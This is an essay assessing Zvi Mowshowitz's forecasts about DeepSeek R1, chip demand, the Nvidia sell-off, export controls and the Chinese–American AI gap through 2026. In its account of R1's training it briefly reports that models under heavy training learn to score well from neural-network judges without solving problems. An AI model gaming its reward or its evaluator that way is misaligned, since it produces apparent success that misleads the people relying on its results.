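# Zvi Mowshowitz on DeepSeek R1, China and the compute race: forecasts and outcomes

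## What DeepSeek released and how people read it in January 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that grew out of a hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, at a small fraction of the price. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone could download, run and alter it. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, lost about 17% of its market value in a day. Investors, journalists and officials then argued about what a cheap Chinese model meant for American companies spending tens of billions of dollars on computing power ("compute"), and about US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment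 to China.

Zvi Mowshowitz followed the episode almost day by day in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, his widely read newsletter on AI. He describes his politics as close to libertarian and uses the models he writes about, so he welcomed R1 as a product. But he also believes that AI more capable than humans could kill everyone, and he worried about the precedent R1 set. Much of each post is other people's remarks with his replies.

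### The releases and the posts

DeepSeek released V3, the general-purpose language model underneath R1, in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it is far cheaper to run than its size suggests. On 31 December, Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek v3* called it clearly the best open model. It exceeded his expectations, and he thought it was plausibly level with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, but below Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. He also thought a chip shortage had held DeepSeek back, since it had only a limited supply of H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with an earlier US limit on sales to China.

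R1 followed on 20 January, according to Siegler's *DeepSought* (2026), and Mowshowitz reviewed it the same week. DeepSeek's phone app had been out since 11 January but had drawn little notice abroad. Over the weekend of 25 and 26 January it climbed to first place in Apple's US store. 404 Media's *DeepSeek Mania Shakes AI Industry to Its Core* reported both the app's rise and the sharp fall in Nvidia's shares, which came on Monday 27 January. Mowshowitz published a post on the panic that day, another on the Wednesday, *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, and a fifth, *DeepSeek: Don't Panic*, at the end of the month.

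Very little new information about the technology came out between the release and the crash, but many more people heard about it over that weekend. The weights, the paper and the price had already been public for a week, and V3 for a month. A year later, Siegler found that the app had fallen out of the top 500 in the US store and ChatGPT was back in first place.

### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a version of V3 trained almost entirely to continue text, and applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward is for a mathematical answer that matches the known result, or code that passes a set of tests. The format reward is for keeping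 the reasoning inside marked tags, apart from the answer. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek also avoided using a second neural network as a judge, because its researchers had seen models under heavy training learn to get high scores from such judges without solving the problem.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, grades each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. For each question the model produces 16 answers, and answer *i*, with reward *r_i*, receives an "advantage":

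A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward counts only accuracy, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the rare right answers much more likely and the wrong ones somewhat less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score the same and the question contributes nothing to training, so the method works only if the base model already succeeds some of the time. Others had tried much the same method on weaker models with poor results, and Mowshowitz thought the obvious explanation for why it now worked was that base models had improved.

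This procedure turned V3-Base into a model called R1-Zero without any worked examples. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised version of the paper. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and it began to stop and recheck its work, often with the word "wait". DeepSeek-AI called one such passage an "aha moment". In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Mowshowitz enjoyed the phrase but asked whether anyone should have expected otherwise, since human writing is full of these habits, a model trained on it has already picked them up, and the rewards favour whichever ones work.

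R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable example solutions, then repeated the reinforcement learning, adding a reward for keeping to one language. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, describes the later stages. DeepSeek had the model generate many candidate answers, kept the best, added examples of writing and other general tasks, and trained on the resulting set of about 800,000 examples. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Mowshowitz noticed that honesty, usually the third goal alongside these two, was missing, and expected this to cause trouble.

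DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. Some of the smaller models can run on a good laptop, but the full R1 needs far more memory.

Users of R1 could read its entire chain of thought, which OpenAI hid in o1. Mowshowitz came to prefer the reasoning to the answers, because he could see where the model had misread a question and reword it. He pointed out that Google's Gemini Flash Thinking had shown its reasoning weeks earlier and that hardly anyone had noticed.

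### Where Mowshowitz placed it

Mowshowitz judged R1 to be "a notch below o1" and further behind o1 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version, and the o3 models that OpenAI was about to release. He thought it was the best open model by a wide margin. His rating was a little lower than the public assessments of DeepSeek, which claimed performance comparable to o1 on reasoning tasks, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who congratulated DeepSeek on "an o1-level reasoning model". Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes a similar early consensus that R1 was mostly less capable than o1 but well ahead of everything else on many tasks.

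Mowshowitz based this judgement on users' reports, a few trials of his own, and published benchmarks, which he treats as upper bounds. In one trial he gave R1 a puzzle in which three players each name a whole number, and the player with the smallest number that nobody else named wins. R1 checked its work, found a mistake, briefly switched to Chinese, and still failed to find the equilibrium after three prompts. The trial is informative, but a few like it cannot measure a gap as narrow as "a notch".

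DeepSeek charged about $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, roughly 27 times as much. Mowshowitz at first thought R1's price advantage was closer to tenfold for people who wanted only the final answer, because they also had to pay for its reasoning tokens. A reader corrected him, pointing out that OpenAI also billed for o1's reasoning tokens, even though customers could not see them.

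More of his later argument depends on another statement in the same review, that DeepSeek was "strongly compute limited". He saw no clear reason why the same techniques with more chips would not have produced a stronger model, though he left open how much stronger. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator he often quotes, thought DeepSeek could reach the level of o3 within a month if it had the compute. Mowshowitz did not rule that out, but he doubted that progress would be so simple or fast.

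Going from V3 to R1 had probably taken only a few million dollars of compute. He also argued that, from then on, anyone who published the weights of a strong base model was in effect publishing a reasoning version too, because somebody else could make one cheaply and nobody could recall the weights. Most of the market commentary passed over this conclusion.

### The rival readings

Many investors and journalists took R1 as evidence that the best AI needs far fewer chips than the industry was buying. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the not so Sputnik moment*, wrote that DeepSeek had shown the best models "can be matched with much less computational power", and that this challenged the "brute force" strategy of building ever larger models and data centres. The journalist Karen Hao similarly called relentless scaling "not the only, and far from the best" way to develop AI. A newspaper columnist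 carried by HeraldNet compared R1's $6 million in raw computing power with what OpenAI and Google were spending, and asked what those billions had been for. Jeffrey Emanuel, in a long technical case against Nvidia's shares, concluded that the whole industry had been "massively over-provisioning compute resources". Malik and Hao were criticising an approach to research and Emanuel was valuing a company, but all three inferred that if one laboratory can get this far on few chips, the others need fewer as well. That doesn't follow, because the others might use the same methods on the chips they already have to build something better.

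Other people focused mainly on the fact that DeepSeek was Chinese. Gavekal (2025), an investment research firm, told its clients that China had "leapfrogged" the West in AI as it had in cars, solar panels and batteries. On the morning of the crash, Hetzner (2025) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote more soberly that China had "roughly caught up" and that any strategy built on a lasting American lead was fragile. Mowshowitz agreed that such a strategy was fragile but rejected the claim that China had roughly caught up.

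Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.ai, said he felt vindicated, having predicted in his book *AI Superpowers* that the United States would lead in breakthroughs while China would be better and faster at engineering. R1 fits that prediction well, and so does Mowshowitz's description of DeepSeek as a brilliant "fast follower" of OpenAI.

Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, argued that a newcomer whose breakout product is this good is usually improving steeply, and that its next product will be the real shock. His examples included the first iPhone and early SpaceX. Mowshowitz replied that most of those newcomers had overtaken slow incumbents with a new kind of idea, whereas DeepSeek's rivals already had the idea and were investing hard. Wong did not think the American companies were finished. He called the market's reaction overdone and suspected that nobody would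 have panicked if a university laboratory in the Midwest had published the same work. Malik, who disagreed with Mowshowitz about chips, made the same point about an American university.

Some concluded from China's success that the American export controls had failed. Gavekal thought the attempt to hold China back had always been short-sighted, given the country's capital and talent. A variant of this argument was that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become efficient. Mowshowitz had already acknowledged in December that scarcity had made DeepSeek better at optimisation, but he considered the scarcity a reason to keep the controls.

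Another group disagreed with all of these readings and called R1 impressive and close to trend. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, denied that the release was a turning point. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, did not think R1 showed that compute had stopped mattering, that America's lead was over, or that the controls were failing. His last point carries some weight because he was himself sceptical of the controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay that V3 and R1 were roughly in line with a steady decline in training costs of about fourfold a year, according to Mowshowitz's summary. Amodei was defending his own company's position as well as a policy he favoured.

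Mowshowitz admitted that readers would have to judge how much of the calm was hindsight. Ball had the best evidence of foresight, because he had bet that a Chinese laboratory would reproduce o1's approach within three months of its release. Mowshowitz was present when Ball made the bet and vouched for it, but did not claim the same foresight for himself. He thought a Chinese reasoning model was bound to come eventually, but that nobody should have expected one so soon or so good. All three men agreed that V3 was the bigger surprise, and V3 had been public for four weeks before the market moved.

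The main disagreements are about whether cheaper models would reduce or increase demand for chips, how far Chinese models trailed American ones and whether that gap would shrink, and how Washington and Beijing would respond. Mowshowitz made forecasts on each, mostly without probabilities. For example, he wrote that he believed cheaper models would "on net" raise demand for Nvidia's chips. Readers can check that forecast against events, but they can't score it with standard methods, which require a probability. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

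## Whether cheaper models would mean less spending on chips

### The $5.5 million figure

The case for selling Nvidia rested largely on one number in DeepSeek's paper on V3. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of H800 time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out at the time that Meta had used about 11 times as many chip hours as DeepSeek on Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model. The gap looks bigger in dollars. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index estimated Llama's compute at about $170 million, 30 times DeepSeek's figure. But at $2 an hour, Meta's 30.84 million hours come to only $62 million, so much of the dollar gap comes from pricing the hours differently.

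The $5.576 million is the market price of the compute for one successful training run. It leaves out the cluster, which DeepSeek owned and had carefully tuned for the job. It also leaves out salaries, data, earlier experiments, failed runs and the work of turning V3 into R1. Mowshowitz thought the figure was accurate for what it measured, but that the full cost was "orders of magnitude more".

Outside estimates support him. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek's total server spending at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the servers at $944 million. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guessed that DeepSeek cost $500 million a year to run, and perhaps more than $1 billion. DeepSeek shared its chips with its parent hedge fund, which also used them for trading, so the $1.6 billion isn't the cost of R1 either.

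DeepSeek at first published no cost figure for the step to R1. Patel and colleagues suspected it was hiding how many chips it had. A later peer-reviewed account, which Taboga cites, put the cost of compute for R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000, even less than Mowshowitz had assumed.

A fair comparison is between the costs of two training runs, but some newspapers compared DeepSeek's one run with Google's whole budget. Amodei said Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better model than V3. He reasoned that if costs fall fourfold a year, and V3 was about a factor of two behind on the same curve, it would be normal for V3's run to cost an eighth as much as a year-old American one.

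### R1's price against o1's

The reader who corrected Mowshowitz was right that OpenAI charges for o1's hidden reasoning. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) reported four months before R1 that OpenAI billed reasoning tokens as output, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, still confirms it. Counting these tokens is therefore no reason to reduce the price gap from 27-fold to tenfold.

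The cost gap per task could differ from the gap per token if one model uses more tokens. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) measured the cost per task on a set of abstract puzzles. R1 cost 6 cents a task, while o1 cost 43 cents at its lowest setting and $1.31 at its highest, or about 7 to 22 times as much. R1 also solved fewer of the puzzles, 15.8% compared with between 20.5% and 35% for o1.

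That range seems to support Mowshowitz's tenfold estimate because ARC Prize presumably paid another company to run R1, at a higher price than DeepSeek charged. R1 used about 6,000 tokens a task, so 6 cents a task implies a price of about $10 per million tokens, compared with DeepSeek's $2.19. At DeepSeek's price, the same task would have cost 1.3 cents, and o1 at its lowest setting would have cost 33 times as much. Mowshowitz's first estimate was roughly right for some customers of other hosts, but not for the reason he gave.

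DeepSeek's price may also have been unusually low. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was serving R1 at cost to win customers, and noted that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was even cheaper.

### Why Mowshowitz expected demand to rise

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* recounts that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied the idea to AI during the sell-off: "Jevons paradox strikes again!"

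The paradox holds only under a condition. Suppose each task comes to need *k* times less compute, and the number of tasks people run grows by a factor of *k*^ε, where ε measures how strongly demand responds to cost. Total compute then changes by a factor of

*k*^ε / *k* = *k*^(ε − 1)

If efficiency improves tenfold, total compute rises by 58% when ε is 1.2 and falls by 37% when ε is 0.8. The argument over Nvidia was therefore about whether ε was above 1.

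Mowshowitz did not expect cheaper models to reduce spending on chips. If the best models became as cheap to run as DeepSeek's, he thought, people would use them far more. Large companies would also want chips for training and research, because anyone could apply DeepSeek's published methods with more compute. He suggested that Meta ask what would happen if it trained a model the same way with $5.5 billion instead of $5.5 million.

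Reasoning models made this more plausible, because they let a buyer turn extra compute into better answers. OpenAI's o3 preview scored 75.7% on ARC Prize's puzzles at $20 a task and 87.5% at about $3,400. Cheaper tokens let more buyers get some of that improvement. Patel and colleagues thought people overused the Jevons argument but that it was closer to the truth than the alternative, since DeepSeek's models were already raising the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

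Mowshowitz also said he could be wrong if AI were close to a ceiling, so that more compute added little and people had a fixed list of uses for it. Efficiency would then only make those uses cheaper. A commenter he quoted, posting as Sarah, doubted that demand would rise much before AI agents could work without supervision, especially if good models came to run on laptops. Mowshowitz answered that R1 was far from running on a laptop and that the best results would still need powerful hardware.

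He also thought Nvidia could have sold every chip it made either way, because it priced them low enough that buyers always wanted more. This makes his forecast harder to test. If he was right, Nvidia's sales would grow as fast as the factories allowed, so their growth would be weak evidence of how R1 affected demand.

On the Wednesday after the crash, Mowshowitz asked whether companies should abandon their plans for gigantic data centres, and answered: "No. Of course not. We'll need more."

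### Whether the fall was a mistake

Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value on 27 January (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). Mowshowitz thought the shares had moved in the wrong direction. The facts about R1 were already a week old, and Nvidia would presumably also have fallen on the opposite news, that AI progress was hitting a wall. He put the drop down mainly to "the vibes". Many investors had bought Nvidia because it was rising and they feared missing out, and those who had borrowed to buy had to sell when the mood turned. Bitcoin, which had nothing to do with DeepSeek, also fell by about 5%. He wrote, "I bought more Nvidia today". Many on Wall Street agreed with him, including those in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) who called the reaction "overdone".

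But there were several reasonable arguments for selling, including one about profit margins. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, described the price pressure on American companies after R1, when OpenAI announced that even free users of ChatGPT would get o3-mini. Companies buy chips with profits or with money from investors and lenders who hope for profits, so a price war could reduce spending on chips even while usage grew. Mowshowitz accepted the point about price pressure and thought R1 could be quite bad for OpenAI.

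Nvidia could also lose customers or have to cut its prices even if total demand for compute rose. Mowshowitz rejected Emanuel's claim that the industry had bought too many chips, but he thought Emanuel had a good argument that Nvidia's advantages over its competitors were weaker than investors believed. R1, for example, has to hold all its parameters in memory but uses only a small share of them for each token, which favours hardware with cheap memory. Alex Cheema, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calculated that memory cost $312.50 per gigabyte on an Nvidia H100, $104 on a rival chip from AMD and $26 on Apple's M2 Ultra. Apple's chip moves data only about a quarter as fast as the H100, so it suits a single user better than a data centre with thousands of users.

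Investors may also have feared tighter limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, which a Chinese success on Nvidia hardware made more likely. Later that week, reports appeared that the Trump administration might restrict the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Mowshowitz granted that this was a sound reason for the price to fall. Trump's threat of tariffs on Taiwanese chips is a weaker explanation for Monday's fall, because it became public after the market closed that day and the shares barely reacted.

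Taboga compared share prices around R1 with those around Kimi K3, a strong model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 at prices much nearer those of its American rivals:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
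| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (a Chinese AI company) | not listed | −35.1% |

In January 2025, shares in companies that sold chips fell much further than shares in companies that bought them, and Meta's rose. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found a similar pattern across American companies. Those most exposed to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those least exposed, which suggests that investors expected users of AI to benefit from a free model. Investors seem to have judged that AI would become cheaper and chip sellers would suffer, rather than lost confidence in American technology as a whole. Nvidia's shares fell less after Kimi K3, which came with no claim of very cheap training, and this fits that reading.

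This counts against Mowshowitz's explanation, though not decisively. Forced selling could have deepened a fall that began for other reasons, and the specific judgement could have been wrong. Taboga also warns that these are raw price changes and don't isolate the effect of either model. Both periods were in earnings season, and the second overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran.

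Nvidia's shares rose 8.8% on Tuesday after falling 16.91%. Mowshowitz wrote that Nvidia got half the loss back, which is slightly too high. The rise was from a lower price, so it recovered only 43% of the loss. On Wednesday the shares fell again by about 5%, to around 86% of their price before the first fall.

### What happened to spending

Mowshowitz was right that American companies wouldn't cut their spending. By the end of that week, Meta and Microsoft had both repeated their plans to spend tens of billions of dollars, the financial news company Blockworks reported. According to the companies' accounts, Meta's capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, and Alphabet's rose from $53 billion to $91 billion. At the start of 2026, Meta planned to spend $115–135 billion that year and Alphabet $175–185 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that computing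 cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

Taboga calls this growth "Jevons paradox in practice". His best evidence is from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can use hundreds of models. Its traffic grew from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, or 109-fold. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or about 47-fold over the same 18 months. Usage therefore grew faster than costs fell, as the paradox requires.

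The comparison is rough because OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's token use, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). Part of its growth may also be customers switching from other services. Estimates of the fall in costs vary too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the task and performance level.

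A bigger problem is that models also became more capable as they got cheaper. Sarah had said that demand would depend on agents. Borri and colleagues found that agentic requests, in which a model calls on outside tools, grew from almost nothing in 2024 to about half of all tokens by April 2026. Much of the new demand probably came from these new capabilities, and some of it would have appeared without any gain in efficiency. Mowshowitz correctly forecast that demand would rise, but it's hard to tell how much of the rise was due to lower costs.

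The people who thought the industry relied too heavily on compute were partly right as well. A company can improve a model without enlarging the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), credits the reinforcement learning that follows this stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code. This gives some support to Malik and Hao, who had doubted that building ever larger models was the best way forward.

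Yet reinforcement learning also needs a lot of compute, as Patel and colleagues noted, and they had seen AI companies respond to earlier gains in efficiency by spending more in total. Research needs chips too, because researchers have to test their ideas for better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this in which the rate of progress is proportional to

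(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same researchers, ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the progress. The exponents behind this figure are assumptions, but they show how a company can rely on better algorithms and still want every chip it can get. When Emanuel inferred from R1 that there would be an oversupply of chips, he overlooked their use in developing better algorithms.

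### What the later share price can prove

Mowshowitz's purchase lost value at first. Nvidia traded between about $117 and $128 on 27 January, the day of the crash. In early April 2025, after Trump announced broad tariffs, it closed at about $94 and briefly traded below $87. By late August 2026 the company was worth more than $5.4 trillion, or roughly $223 a share, according to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Narrow Loss to 4.12% in 11:08 a.m. ET Snapshot* (2026) recorded a lower price of $166.57 on 12 November. The company then gained more than $950 billion in market value in one day when it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026).

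Even at $166.57, the shares were about 30% above their highest price on the day he bought. He had made a good investment, but that doesn't prove the market was wrong. Suppose Nvidia would be worth 120 if demand for chips kept growing and 40 if it collapsed. A price of 100 then implies a 75% chance of growth, and a price of 83 implies 54%. Investors who sold the shares down to 83 would still have thought growth more likely than not. The growth that followed was consistent with both their forecast and his, so it can't show whether the right probability in January 2025 was 54%, 75% or something higher.

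The price in 2026 also reflects tariffs, AI agents, a change of chief executive and much else that nobody could have known when R1 came out. Tuesday's rebound is better evidence of an overreaction, because so little had changed overnight. But it recovered less than half of the loss, and most of that gain was gone a day later.

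## Whether Chinese labs would catch the American ones

### The forecasts of January 2025

In January 2025 Mowshowitz expected DeepSeek to improve quickly and the American companies to stay ahead of it. He fully expected "a v4 and r2 some time in 2025" that would far surpass V3 and R1 and probably every other model then on the market. He expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to far surpass those models too by the end of the year. The United States had tightened its export controls, so DeepSeek would find the next generation of chips harder to get than the last, and he thought it risked "falling rather far behind", though he didn't say how far.

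Yishan Wong, who had predicted that DeepSeek's next product would be the real shock, thought China might even reach AGI first, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.

DeepSeek had up to then moved faster than Mowshowitz thought anyone should have expected. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November and the finished model in January 2025, so Dean Ball won his three-month bet whichever version of o1 one counts from.

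Dario Amodei estimated that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He also expected R1's near-parity with o1 to be brief. The reinforcement learning that turns a general model into a reasoning model was so new that nobody had spent much on it yet, and he thought a company with few chips could keep up only until the American companies scaled it up.

### The year without an R2

DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025 and called the new version, R1-0528, a "minor trial upgrade". The research group Epoch AI found that it scored 76% on a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 72% for the original R1 and 84% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a test of fixing bugs in real software it scored 33%, well below Claude 4. Some users blamed the software result on Epoch AI's standard test setup, which they thought suited R1 badly. The forecaster Peter Wildeford used test results like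 these to estimate that DeepSeek was about four months behind the best American models in competition mathematics, five in science and eleven in software.

In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, Mowshowitz wrote that people could learn little from a minor update and that R2 would be a better test. He said an impressive R2 within a few months would be "a huge deal". A disappointing one would be strong evidence that the January panic had been an overreaction, and a long delay would also be informative. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, disagreed. He expected DeepSeek to build R2 on much the same base model as R1, so it would reveal little about where the company would be later.

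R2 didn't arrive. In August the Financial Times, which Mowshowitz quotes in *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment*, reported that DeepSeek had planned to launch it in May. Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, but after persistent technical failures it went back to Nvidia for training. Instead of R2, DeepSeek released V3.1, which combined its general and reasoning models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave it 60 points against R1's 59. Mowshowitz tried to poll his followers about it, but more than 90% of respondents had no opinion and only wanted to see the results. He assumed it was a small upgrade.

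V3.2 followed in December, and DeepSeek claimed that it performed as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. In *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, Mowshowitz judged it excellent for the price and strongest in mathematics, but not one of the world's most capable models. One tester he quotes found that Speciale, a version of V3.2 that reasons for longer, produced about 47,000 tokens per answer at 30 to 40 tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second, an answer would take about 22 minutes. Mowshowitz also noted that DeepSeek had admitted in its own paper that open models had been falling further behind closed ones since R1.

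Artificial Analysis was more favorable, ranking V3.2 fifth among all models, according to TechTalks' *What makes DeepSeek-V3.2 so efficient?* (2025). Mowshowitz relied heavily on how little his readers and contacts said about a model. That is reasonable evidence about whether a model is the best available, because those people try every model that might be, but it is much weaker evidence about a cheap model that companies might use inside their own products.

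Mowshowitz's forecast for 2025 was wrong about the releases, since neither V4 nor R2 appeared that year. It was more accurate about capabilities. V3.2 was well ahead of R1, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were far better than the models available in January. R2's long absence also fits his view that DeepSeek was short of chips, though if the Financial Times was right, Chinese officials, rather than American export controls, caused some of the delay.

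### V4

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3.2, and both versions can take in a million tokens at once. DeepSeek's technical report placed V4 three to six months behind the best models. In *DeepSeek V4*, ChinaTalk ranked it first among Chinese open models but said the gap to American models felt wider than that.

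Independent results were mostly worse than DeepSeek's estimate. Artificial Analysis placed V4-Pro behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a model from the phone maker Xiaomi, and level with Alibaba's Qwen3.6, according to *DeepSeek V4 falls behind competitors open and closed models* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute tested V4-Pro on long simulated cyberattacks, and it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model at such tasks even when it was new. The Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, judged V4 worse than the leading American models and more expensive than its Chinese competitors.

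In *AI #166*, his newsletter that week, Mowshowitz called V4 strong engineering but "not a frontier model, nor a DeepSeek moment". He thought a lack of compute had forced DeepSeek to concentrate on efficiency. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, which lets rivals copy each improvement, so its efficiency advantage never builds up. Teortaxes relayed an account that a lack of compute had also delayed the release, because DeepSeek wanted to offer V4 for free and expected a surge in users. Ball wrote that R1 was still the closest he had seen a Chinese model get to the American frontier. He also admitted to another failed prediction, that Chinese companies would have stopped publishing the weights of their best models by then. He now thought those models were too far behind for anyone in China to feel the need to withhold them.

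Teortaxes rated V4 much higher. He called it a triumph and thought DeepSeek could reach the level of GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Mythos within four to nine months if it got 50,000 more of Nvidia's Hopper chips. Mowshowitz doubted that compute was all DeepSeek needed to reach the frontier. He wrote that it specialised in efficiency and had shown nothing better despite having had a long time to do so. He also asked why a company with so much money and political support wasn't simply buying the compute. That last argument is weak and conflicts with his belief that the export controls were working. If they were, DeepSeek couldn't get enough chips at any price.

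On 31 July DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, which overtook V4-Pro on independent tests. The architecture hadn't changed, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, so the gain came from further fine-tuning. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported that the new Flash came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of complex coding, and cost 28 cents for output that Anthropic sold for $25. Teortaxes had predicted in April that an update within one to four months would embarrass V4's critics. He was partly right, since DeepSeek had rushed out an unfinished model, as it had with R1, and April's results understated what V4 could become. But Opus 4.8, which the new Flash came close to matching, was no longer the best American model by July.

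### The other Chinese laboratories

By then DeepSeek was no longer clearly the best Chinese lab either. Nathan Lambert wrote in November 2025 that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were all becoming household names, and that some Chinese companies with top benchmark scores had started building such models only after DeepSeek's success (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, took first place among open models on Artificial Analysis' index in June 2026. A month later Moonshot released Kimi K3, an even stronger model.

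Mowshowitz followed these companies, but DeepSeek remained his reference point. In July 2026 he listed the ten events since R1 most likely to have caused another "DeepSeek moment". Four were DeepSeek releases and three were Kimi models. None was from Alibaba, though he half expected a new Qwen model the following week. The omission isn't an error, because the list is about excitement rather than quality. The larger problem is that his January 2025 forecast was about only one company. DeepSeek did slip back as he had feared, but that was a poor guide to how China as a whole would do.

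A simple calculation shows why the number of laboratories matters. Suppose each has a 30% chance of producing an outstanding model in a given half-year. With one laboratory, the chance of at least one such model is 30%. With five independent ones it is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

The real figure would be lower, because the Chinese labs face the same chip shortage and would tend to struggle at the same time. But a problem like DeepSeek's failed training on Huawei chips can stop one lab without stopping the rest.

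### How far behind

People usually measure the gap in time:

lag = today's date − the date when an American company first released a model as good

The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops at once. If V3.2 was level with GPT-5, DeepSeek was four months behind on the day it released V3.2. Just before it released V4, it was more than eight months behind, though its abilities may not have changed. Estimates made just after a Chinese release therefore understate the usual lag.

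Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In the company's own tests, it was mostly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Willison's *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, quotes Axios as announcing that China had erased America's lead, and he calls that claim wrong. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) was more careful, and warned that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability in real work. Moonshot had run every test at the highest effort setting, which uses far more tokens than usual.

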